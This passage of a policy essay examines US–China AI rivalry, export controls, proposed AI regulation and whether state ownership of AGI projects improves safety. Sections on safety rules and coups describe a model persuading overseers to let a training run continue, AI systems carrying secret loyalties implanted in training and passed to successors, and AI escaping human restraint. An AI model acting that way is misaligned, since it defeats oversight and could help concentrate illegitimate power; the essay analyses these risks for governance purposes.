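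The July 2025 plan tells agencies to remove rules that slow AI down, speed up permits for data centres, and promote exports of American chips, models and software to allies. It provides no money, and its goals are not binding, as McDermott Will & Emery's *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* points out. The plan also leaves frontier models to private companies and sets no target for AGI.

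The law firm found that the plan mirrors many of Trump's existing aims, including deregulation and support for American manufacturing. He would probably have pursued these aims even without competition from China, so China was mainly an argument for them. But the plan also asked CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models, which was a direct response to China's progress.

### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025, Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an executive order that begins by describing "a race for global technology dominance" in AI (Trump administration, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, 2025). His administration compared the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project (Hendrix, *Trump Executive Order Launches AI 'Genesis Mission'*, 2025).

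The Energy Department leads the Genesis Mission, which is meant to use AI in science, and wants to double the productivity and impact of American research, according to *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025). The order requires the department to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and automated laboratories so that AI agents can propose and test hypotheses. The department must also choose at least 20 problems to work on, in fields such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors.

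The order made spending depend on funding from Congress. In December 2025 the department announced just over $320 million for the first projects, less than 1% of what the Manhattan Project cost in today's money.

This is a state AI programme, but its goal is not AGI. Its closest Chinese counterpart is the science part of the AI+ plan, not BIGAI. An AI system that could do research in many fields would be a large step towards AGI, but the order doesn't direct anyone to build one. The Energy Department proposed a similar programme in 2024, under President Biden, so the idea predates the race described in Trump's order.

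### AGI in the defence act

Congress addressed AGI directly in the annual defence act of December 2025. Section 1535 required the defence secretary to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The committee must meet quarterly and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025).

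Its members are senior defence officials who have to study how soon AGI might arrive and how close America's adversaries are to it, as ARI's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* explains. Their work could give Congress a better account of China's progress than the annual threat assessments do. The order does not extend to building AGI, and Congress has not funded the AGI programme that the USCC recommended in 2024.

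Other parts of the act were clearly responses to China. The act bars the Pentagon from using DeepSeek's models, except under waivers for research and national security, and requires intelligence agencies to remove them from their systems, Legis1 reports. It also requires the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states, according to Lawfare.

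### From the first chip controls to the H20

Export controls are the clearest case of a policy that China caused. They cost some of America's richest companies a lot of business, which politicians would have little reason to accept if China were only an excuse. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) cover the main decisions up to August 2025.

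| Date | Decision | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Limits on chips that foreign factories make for Huawei with American technology | Security fears about Huawei |
| October 2022 | Limits on advanced AI chips for China as a whole, including Nvidia's A100 and H100 | Chinese military use of commercial technology |
| 2023 | Wider limits, covering Nvidia's A800 and H800 | Nvidia had designed both chips to stay within the 2022 limits |
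| December 2024 | Limits on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools | China's efforts to make its own AI chips |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | Chinese access to chips through other countries |
| May 2025 | A decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule | Protests from industry and allies |
| July 2025 | An end to licence requirements for chip-design software | China had agreed to resume licences for rare-earth magnets |
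| August 2025 | Permission to sell Nvidia's H20, with 15% of the proceeds going to the US government | A deal with Nvidia during trade talks with China |

Nvidia easily worked around the early rules with the A800 and H800. It slowed the connections between its chips by a third, which made them legal to sell, and DeepSeek then used the H800 to train its models.

China also caused some of the loosening. American manufacturers need Chinese rare-earth magnets, and Washington gave up its limits on chip-design software to get them. The Commerce Department reportedly held back other measures during tariff talks. In these cases officials were reacting to China's control of minerals, not to how close its labs are to AGI.

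### Selling the H200

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much better chip than the H20, in return for a 25% fee to the government, JD Supra reports. The following month, Commerce began reviewing such sales case by case instead of refusing them by default. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), a seller must show that the sale won't reduce the supply for American customers, that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the chip.

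Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, argued that controlled chip sales to China would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Other supporters say that Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips will remain dependent on American technology, whereas a ban would leave the market to Huawei. Opponents reply that American chips fill a gap China can't yet fill itself, and that China will pursue self-sufficiency whatever the US sells.

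The arguments for and against selling chips to China are both about beating China, but they rest on different assumptions about how long the race will last. If AGI is two or three years away, the computing power Chinese labs have now matters more than Huawei's future sales, and Washington should refuse to sell. The case for selling is stronger if the race will last for decades.

Beijing's response weakened the dependence argument. Soon after Trump's announcement, Sacks said China was rejecting the H200 (Roy, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, 2026). In July, Kessler told Congress that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Beijing approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company had American permission to buy up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to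 stay outside mainland China (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related products in its third quarter, then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). If each chip cost about $30,000, that would be roughly 80,000 chips, fewer than the largest American data centres hold. The sales therefore helped Chinese labs less than opponents had feared, mostly because Beijing itself limited them. According to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

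Security concerns don't explain why the US government takes 25% of the price of H200s sold to China, because the payment doesn't make the chips any less useful to a Chinese lab. The Congressional Research Service also questioned whether the earlier 15% arrangement was legal, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

### Closing the rental loophole

Chinese companies could still rent computing power from data centres abroad that used better chips than the companies were allowed to buy. On 16 November 2026 Commerce issued a rule against this. Under Morrison Foerster's reading, an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides companies based in China with computing power equivalent to more than about 760 H200s. Data centres that already exceed this threshold have 90 days to get a licence for those customers or risk future restrictions.

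Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need licences for chips, because Commerce thinks the risk of smuggling is higher there. The same rule that tightened these chip controls formally abolished most of the Diffusion Rule, including the special category it used to control the weights of advanced AI models.

The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Commerce had been late to restrict exports to the company. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*). If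 so, concern about Beijing's reaction helped delay a rule aimed at China.

Congress wants to limit the administration's freedom to make such choices. On 8 December the House's annual defence bill included three sets of chip controls, and Bloomberg reported that Congress was on track to pass them within days (AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts*, 2026). The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China. An earlier version, which would also have banned exports of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips for two years, passed in committee 42 to 2, according to Introl's *The H200 Paradox*. The Chip Security Act would help officials track exported chips, and the Match Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to adopt American limits on chipmaking tools.

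### Chinese models in American companies

Policymakers in Washington also worry about Chinese technology coming into the United States. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to adapt. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* in The Record.

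The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and developing better American open models. The USCC's proposals from the same month were less strict because they would let operators of critical infrastructure use a Chinese model after an independent review.

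A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers doesn't have to send any data to China. The greater dangers are that the model has hidden flaws, such as a tendency to write insecure code in certain situations, or that its developer stops releasing new versions. The popularity of Chinese models is a good reason to test them before using them in a power station, though it isn't evidence of either danger.

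China caused this concern by making models that American companies prefer. A ban alone would leave those companies with more expensive closed models, so the chairs' proposal for American alternatives matters as much as the restrictions. The proposal would also benefit American developers who would want public support for open models even without Chinese competition.

### China in the debate over slowing down

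People who want to slow AI development have to explain what would happen if China didn't slow down too. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Signers need not think that the United States should slow down alone. But the tools would resolve the concern about China only if Beijing agreed to use them and let others verify that it was doing so.

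In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown, with support from Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. Amodei opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and government power to block dangerous training. A lab would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

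One such wait would fit within the American lead, since Chinese models are roughly four to nine months behind. Three waits in a row could use up most or all of that lead if Chinese labs kept their current pace. But those labs might also slow down, because they would have fewer new American models to learn from.

Amodei has also used China to argue for export controls. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, he wrote that withholding chips from autocracies would give democracies a buffer that they could use to build AI more carefully.

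Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He intended to leave AI regulation "exactly where it is", Mills (2026) reports in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*.

Axios reported in December that Sacks had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was trying to shape the rules to suit itself. Anthropic could benefit from rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. But this is an objection to Anthropic's motives, and a self-interested company can still propose a useful safety test. The objection also doesn't depend on whether China has an AI industry.

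Three major bills before Congress would each create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). They differ in how far they would go:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
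- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

An American regulator could keep a Chinese model out of federal offices or off the US market, but it couldn't stop DeepSeek from training one in Hangzhou. Testing rules that delay a lab by a few weeks would reduce the American lead only slightly. Limits on the growth of capabilities could reduce it much more, so they depend more heavily on an agreement with Beijing or on effective chip controls.

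The argument from China is strongest against the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development, and a lasting American ban would eventually give China time to catch up, whatever lead the US had. Supporters could reply that if superintelligence is likely to escape human control, building it first would not protect the US from China.

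### Talks with Beijing

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. According to the Heritage Foundation (2026), the main results of the first summit, in Beijing in May, were planned boards for trade and investment, Chinese purchases of American goods, and a concept called "constructive strategic stability". The two leaders also told their officials to set up a channel for talks on AI.

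When Xi visited Washington in late September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Both leaders rejected calls from the American technology industry to slow AI down, according to *Trump hails 'very productive' talks with China's Xi* (2026). Trump also said his government would rename AI "super intelligence", so American officials who now speak of a "superintelligence" dialogue with China mean talks about AI in general.

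Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Either government could use the incident channel to warn the other if, for example, one of its AI systems began attacking foreign computers without orders. The warning could keep the other government from mistaking an accident for a deliberate attack. But by 17 November officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

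After the third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He also described the agreement more narrowly, saying that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The narrower wording might allow a drone to choose its own targets in a small battle. Either version would go further than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that people should control the use of nuclear weapons.

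Neither version would limit the training of more capable models. Bessent said the two countries' competition for AI supremacy would not affect the agreement. He still wanted American labs to keep their lead, which he saw as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The talks show that Beijing will discuss the risks of AI, but they are weak evidence that it would accept limits on AGI, because an incident channel would not slow either country's progress. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

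## Does government ownership make advanced AI safer?

A trained model behaves the same way whoever owns it. Government ownership can make AI safer only if it changes how the developers work, who checks their results, how well they protect the model, or who can give it orders. Some of these changes conflict. For example, the secrecy that might protect a state project from Chinese spies would also exclude scientists who could find its mistakes.

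Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compared several Western AGI projects with a single centralised one in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They assumed the labs would work closely with the US government in either case. A government could own several competing labs, but people who want a state project usually want it to centralise the work, so state ownership would probably also mean fewer projects.

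### Misalignment

Competing companies have a reason to release models before they fully understand them. If one government project replaced OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, no American competitor could overtake it while it ran more tests. It could also set a single rule for when to stop, whereas the companies' safety policies let them relax their safeguards if others do.

Fewer projects would also mean fewer chances of a disaster. If five labs each had an independent 5% chance of losing control of an AI system, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 23%. Real labs' risks aren't independent. Labs use similar methods, so they might all make the same mistake, but a near miss at one could also warn the others.

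Forethought expects a single project to reduce domestic racing less than it first appears, because teams inside the project could still compete and regulation could instead slow several companies down together. Competition can also make AI safer. Companies look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, and want customers to trust their products.

Secrecy would remove much of this scrutiny. Outside researchers can test a model that a company sells to the public, but not one kept in a classified building. A project with no rivals could also miss an error that a competitor would have noticed. In 1983, Soviet engineers testing a new reactor in Lithuania found that inserting the control rods, which should slow the reaction, could briefly speed it up. The state ran reactors of the same design at Chernobyl, but the operators there didn't know about the flaw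 when they pressed the shutdown button in April 1986.

A national project would still be racing China. Combining American computing power might lengthen the US lead, unless Beijing combined its own labs too or bureaucracy slowed the American project. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would find it politically hard to announce a pause.

### Safety rules for a single project

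Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, assumes that the US government has already brought AGI development under its direct control. She takes no position on whether it should. Drawing on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, she proposes seven features:

- Staff would report dangerous capabilities through an emergency channel, and could challenge safety decisions anonymously.
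- Technical staff at any level could halt a training run, and agreed risk thresholds would trigger longer pauses.
- A civilian board of technical experts would have legal power to block the next stage of development.
- Auditors would look for gaps in the safety work, while a separate team estimated the chance of a catastrophe.
- An intelligence office would track foreign progress and plan for crises, including an attempted coup by people inside the project.
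- A national laboratory would develop ways to verify an international agreement on AI.
- The project would limit how much of its own research it handed over to AI systems.

A worried engineer would stop a training run by contacting a designated colleague, who would halt it immediately. That colleague would not interact with the model while on duty, so the model couldn't persuade them to let the run continue. The engineer might then have an hour to explain the decision to the auditors and the risk team. A longer pause would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would make the final decision.

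The board would also have to approve each major stage, such as starting a training run or using the finished model for research. The developers would first have to present a "safety case", a structured, evidence-based argument that the next stage was safe. American nuclear regulators similarly require a reactor's designers to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years.

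Nobody can yet make a complete safety case for AI much more capable than today's. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore concludes that pauses would probably be necessary, and that following her rules would delay AGI until researchers made further breakthroughs. She thinks the project should accept this delay, but a president who had promised to reach AGI before China might not accept it.

Her board would get its authority from Congress, and she names the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as perhaps the closest existing model. In June 2025, President Trump dismissed one of that commission's members without accusing him of misconduct. He had already dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the kind of official she suggests for auditing the project. A president could also dismiss the regulators of private AI labs, but her board would be overseeing the president's own project.

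Most of the seven features don't require public ownership. Congress could require private labs to set up dissent channels, admit auditors and present safety cases. A single project could apply one pause rule without domestic competitors overtaking it, although a regulator with power over every lab could do much the same.

### Theft

Government security is stronger than anything a company is likely to adopt alone. Belfield writes that protection against a hostile state could involve hiring only American citizens and questioning staff about their finances, drug use and sex lives. Staff might also need permission to attend a conference abroad, and would work in cramped, windowless rooms without their phones. A company that imposed these rules could lose its researchers to a competitor, and American law would not let it reject non-citizens unless the government required it to. The government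 could impose the rules on every lab without buying any of them.

A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to spend on each. But it would hold all the leading American work, so one successful theft could give China all of it. Forethought expects a single project to be harder to steal from but to attract more serious attacks, perhaps before its defences were ready. A large enough project could have more staff and buildings to protect than the companies it replaced. Hadshar and Davidson think centralisation would do more to keep dangerous models from terrorists and other less capable groups than from China, which has the skill and money to keep trying.

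State agencies also lose secrets. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools it had obtained from the National Security Agency. A month later, North Korean hackers used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across England.

### How AI could make a coup easier

Someone who wants to seize a country needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running, and any of them can refuse. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many soldiers and police carried out their orders slowly or half-heartedly. Enough lawmakers got inside to vote against martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it.

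Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) how AI could remove this protection. It could happen gradually, and the early steps might seem sensible:

1. The armed forces and civil service adopt AI because it is faster and cheaper than people, and because they fear that a rival will do so first.
2. AI takes over jobs in which people could have refused an order, such as operating weapons, watching for protests and running public services.
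3. The AI systems obey whoever is at the top of the organisation. Or they secretly obey someone who built that loyalty into them during training.
4. Once AI does enough of the work, that person can ignore an election or a court. Soldiers and officials may object, but the leader no longer needs them.
5. The same systems then keep the leader in power. Unlike a palace guard, they won't change sides because the pay stops or the crowds grow.

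An AI system with a secret loyalty could pass it on to a successor it helped train, and military systems built from that successor might inherit it. A small group could also keep the most capable models for itself and use them to plan a coup, break into computer networks or design new weapons.

Davidson and his colleagues recommend training AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, whoever asks. They also want independent experts to test the systems for hidden loyalties, several groups to have access to the best models, and no small group to control too much of a country's military AI. The rule Trump and Xi agreed to in November, that people must take part in military decisions, would offer little protection because the person giving the order could be the one seizing power.

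Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum pointed out that alignment would not prevent such a coup. A leader who replaced human guards with AI would also leave nobody able to restrain the AI if it turned out to have its own goals.

All of this requires AI and robots far more capable than those of 2026, and governments willing to depend on them. If armies kept enough people in essential jobs, those people could still refuse orders.

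A single project would make some of these steps easier. It would have no competitor with similar models, and fewer outside experts would be able to find a hidden loyalty in its models. It would also have less commercial reason to sell its best systems, which would leave everyone else with weaker tools to resist.

### A president or a company chief in control

A president already commands the armed forces. He could openly order them to adopt AI systems loyal to him and describe this as modernisation. A company chief has no army, so he would have to work in secret, either by making the systems he sells to the government loyal to himself or by building up military power. If officials found out in time, the police could arrest him.

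In other ways, a private lab's chief executive is harder to restrain than a president. Voters can remove a president, Congress can cut off funding, and judges can rule against him, but they have much less say over who runs a private lab. The chief executive may also understand the models far better than any official does, and can decide who sees how the company trained them.

Private ownership separates control over what the military's AI is for from control over who trains it. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms, and the Pentagon could turn to another company. If the government owned the only leading lab, the president could decide both. The staff could still refuse to do the work, but their refusal would matter less once AI did most of the research.

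Forethought adds that a president has limited time, so he could work much more closely with one project than with several. This is a good reason to prefer several labs even if the government is deeply involved in all of them. But private ownership would protect the public much less if a single company were far ahead and its chief executive were a political ally of the president.

Xi Jinping already holds most of the relevant power in China. He leads the Party and its armed forces, and the legislature abolished presidential term limits in 2018. He still needs military officers, officials and other senior Party members to cooperate, but AI could remove that need whether DeepSeek remained private or became a state laboratory.

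### How a rival might react

A company that sells AI has an obvious commercial motive, and some of its customers may be in a rival country. When a government pays for AGI in the name of national security, its rivals have more reason to think they are the target. Belfield argues that these rivals would fear for their security, sovereignty and prestige, and might respond by racing or threatening force. They might also worry that one national leader could secretly order a surprise attack with the new system.

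This fear would be greater if the winner could dominate everyone else. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that the first project to build AGI would become a de facto world government if the intelligence explosion were large enough. Beijing would have reason to fear that outcome even if a company built AGI first. An American state project would alarm it more, because the US government already has a nuclear arsenal and military alliances in Asia.

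A publicly declared project is also harder to dismiss. If Washington called it a Manhattan Project, Chinese officials who wanted a similar programme could quote the Americans to support their case.

Private ownership of American labs does little to reassure Beijing if the labs seem to work for the government. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cites reports that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Beijing could reasonably conclude that American labs were already part of a national security effort, especially if the labs' leaders kept calling frontier AI a strategic asset that China must not have.

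A US government project could make negotiations easier, because Beijing would have one organisation to deal with and possibly inspect. That would help only if both governments wanted an agreement.

### One project or several

Hadshar and Davidson conclude most firmly that nobody should be confident that centralisation would be good. They tentatively judge that it would probably be bad overall, because of the danger of concentrated power. They think several projects could be secure enough, and that regulation could control the worst effects of competition between them. They also put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, lower than many other researchers do.

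Forethought says this judgement could be wrong if several labs prove impossible to protect, regulation fails, or China can't keep up with a combined American effort. It could also be wrong if someone designs a single project with checks that its leaders couldn't later ignore. For instance, the project could do only the initial training and safety testing, then give slightly weaker models to private companies, which would adapt and compete to sell them. But a government could cancel this arrangement more easily than companies can stop competing.

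Hadshar and Davidson dispute the view that rising training costs make a single project inevitable. They argue that if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to develop, two projects could split the income and both cover their costs. A leading lab might still gain a permanent advantage by using AI to improve AI. To prevent this, a government could require the leader to sell its rivals any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one.

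Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) make a much stronger case against a US national project in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They assume that superintelligence could come soon and that, by default, people would lose control of it. These are their ratings of a national project and of private development with light regulation:

| Danger | US national project | Lightly regulated private labs |
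|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | High | High |
| Misuse, for example by terrorists | Low | High |
| War between great powers | High | Medium |
| Lasting dictatorship or other harmful lock-in | High | Medium |

A national project is better at preventing misuse because it could apply the same safeguards everywhere and limit the spread of dangerous models. But it would also have to keep its lead, prevent theft, avoid war, overcome technical limits, align its AI, turn that AI into a decisive advantage, and avoid an authoritarian power grab. If it had an independent 90% chance of succeeding at each of these seven tasks, its chance of succeeding at all of them would be about 48%.

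Barnett and Scher conclude that such a project would be unacceptably dangerous. They think private labs under light regulation are also extremely unsafe, and want governments to build the means to halt frontier AI worldwide. They accept that a single American project could make a domestic halt simpler, since fewer developers would have to agree.

The two analyses reject a national project for different reasons. Someone who shares MIRI's view of misalignment might accept a good deal of concentrated power to get a reliable way to stop, while someone who shares Hadshar and Davidson's view would worry more about what happens when the AI works as its owners intend.

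### A project shared with allies

Belfield proposes a partnership of allied governments and companies, and compares it with private and national projects on seven qualities. He ranks the allied project first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, resistance to misuse and avoiding a race, second on security, behind a national project, and last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgement, and he describes the paper as a contribution to an unsettled debate.

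His model is the F-35 fighter, which the US developed with allies including Britain, the Netherlands and Australia. The allies' access depended partly on how much they paid, and the US got the aircraft's most advanced capabilities first. An AI partnership would probably work similarly, with the US government making the final decisions after consulting the others. The F-35 programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns, which would be a serious problem in a race.

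Belfield thinks an allied project would frighten Beijing less, because an American president would struggle to persuade several governments in secret to support a surprise attack. The allies would also have some influence over the project. For example, the Netherlands could slow it by withholding chipmaking machines, and Taiwan could do so by withholding chips. But China would still be excluded, and it might see the partnership as a stronger enemy because the group would have more money and chips than the United States has alone.

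The proposal assumes that frontier training will need more and more computing power, until each training run costs tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Very few companies could then afford one, so power would be concentrated even without the partnership. The partnership could eventually get first claim on the most advanced chips, or even become their only buyer, which would bring the remaining private labs into the project. If better methods let smaller developers build AGI cheaply, the case for the partnership would be much weaker.

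More recent proposals are meant to make a shared project look less like a weapons programme. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) discusses the arguments for and against such a project and describes a preferred version. On a Forethought podcast, Hadshar discussed the "Intelsat model", which would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure. Intelsat began in 1964 as an international organisation for communications satellites. Members' votes depended on their investment, and the American share was about 61% at first. A similar arrangement for AGI could suit Washington, but if the United States could outvote everyone else, the project might not reassure the other members, let alone China.

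### The four cases

| | Private US labs under regulation | US state project | Chinese firms under Party control | Chinese state project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Labs race, but outsiders can test released models | No domestic race and one pause rule, but little outside scrutiny | Firms race, but anyone can test open-weight models | No domestic race, but staff may hide bad news from officials |
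| Theft | Several targets with uneven security | Strong security around one very valuable target | Thieves gain little from published weights, more from unreleased work | Strong security around one very valuable target |
| Seizure of power | A lab can refuse the president, but its chief could abuse his position | The president controls both the army and the lab | Party leaders control the army and can put heavy pressure on firms | Party leaders control the army and the lab |
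| Foreign reaction | China may see the labs as arms of the state | China would probably see an arms programme | Washington already suspects state direction | American fears of a Chinese AGI programme would come true |

Government ownership would matter most for the risk of a coup in the United States, because any objection within a state laboratory would have to come from individual employees. It would probably also matter to Beijing, which would find it harder to dismiss a declared American state project as a commercial venture.

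Government ownership would matter less in China, because officials can already stop founders from travelling and block the sale of their companies. The Cairo Review predicts that Beijing will keep steering private labs, since a takeover could drive out the researchers and slow the experiments that made the labs useful. Like Cheng and Katzke, it predicts that Washington will nationalise the labs only as a last resort or after a crisis. An American state project might therefore begin in an emergency, with little time to set up the kind of board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes.

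Enforceable rules affect the risks of misalignment and theft more than who owns the lab does. A private company with independent inspectors and strict security could be safer than a state project without them, though a state project with a powerful board could also be safer than companies that write their own rules.

Courts and elections are better at limiting the abuse of AI than at catching technical mistakes. It took six months for a judge in California to rule on the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, and Americans elect a president only every four years. A lab could train and use a dangerous system in less time than that. Courts and voters also need to know what has happened before they can respond. In December 1949, workers at the government-owned plutonium plant at Hanford released radioactive iodine into the air as part of a secret experiment. People living nearby did not learn about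 the release until 1986.

Inspectors can act earlier if they can examine unfinished models and stop a training run. American labs mostly give government testers access voluntarily, so a law requiring access would improve safety more than government ownership would. Outside testing matters even more in China, which has no competitive national elections and whose courts answer to the Communist Party. For now, foreign researchers can download many of China's best models and test them for dangerous behaviour. A Chinese state project would probably stop publishing its models, which would prevent this testing.
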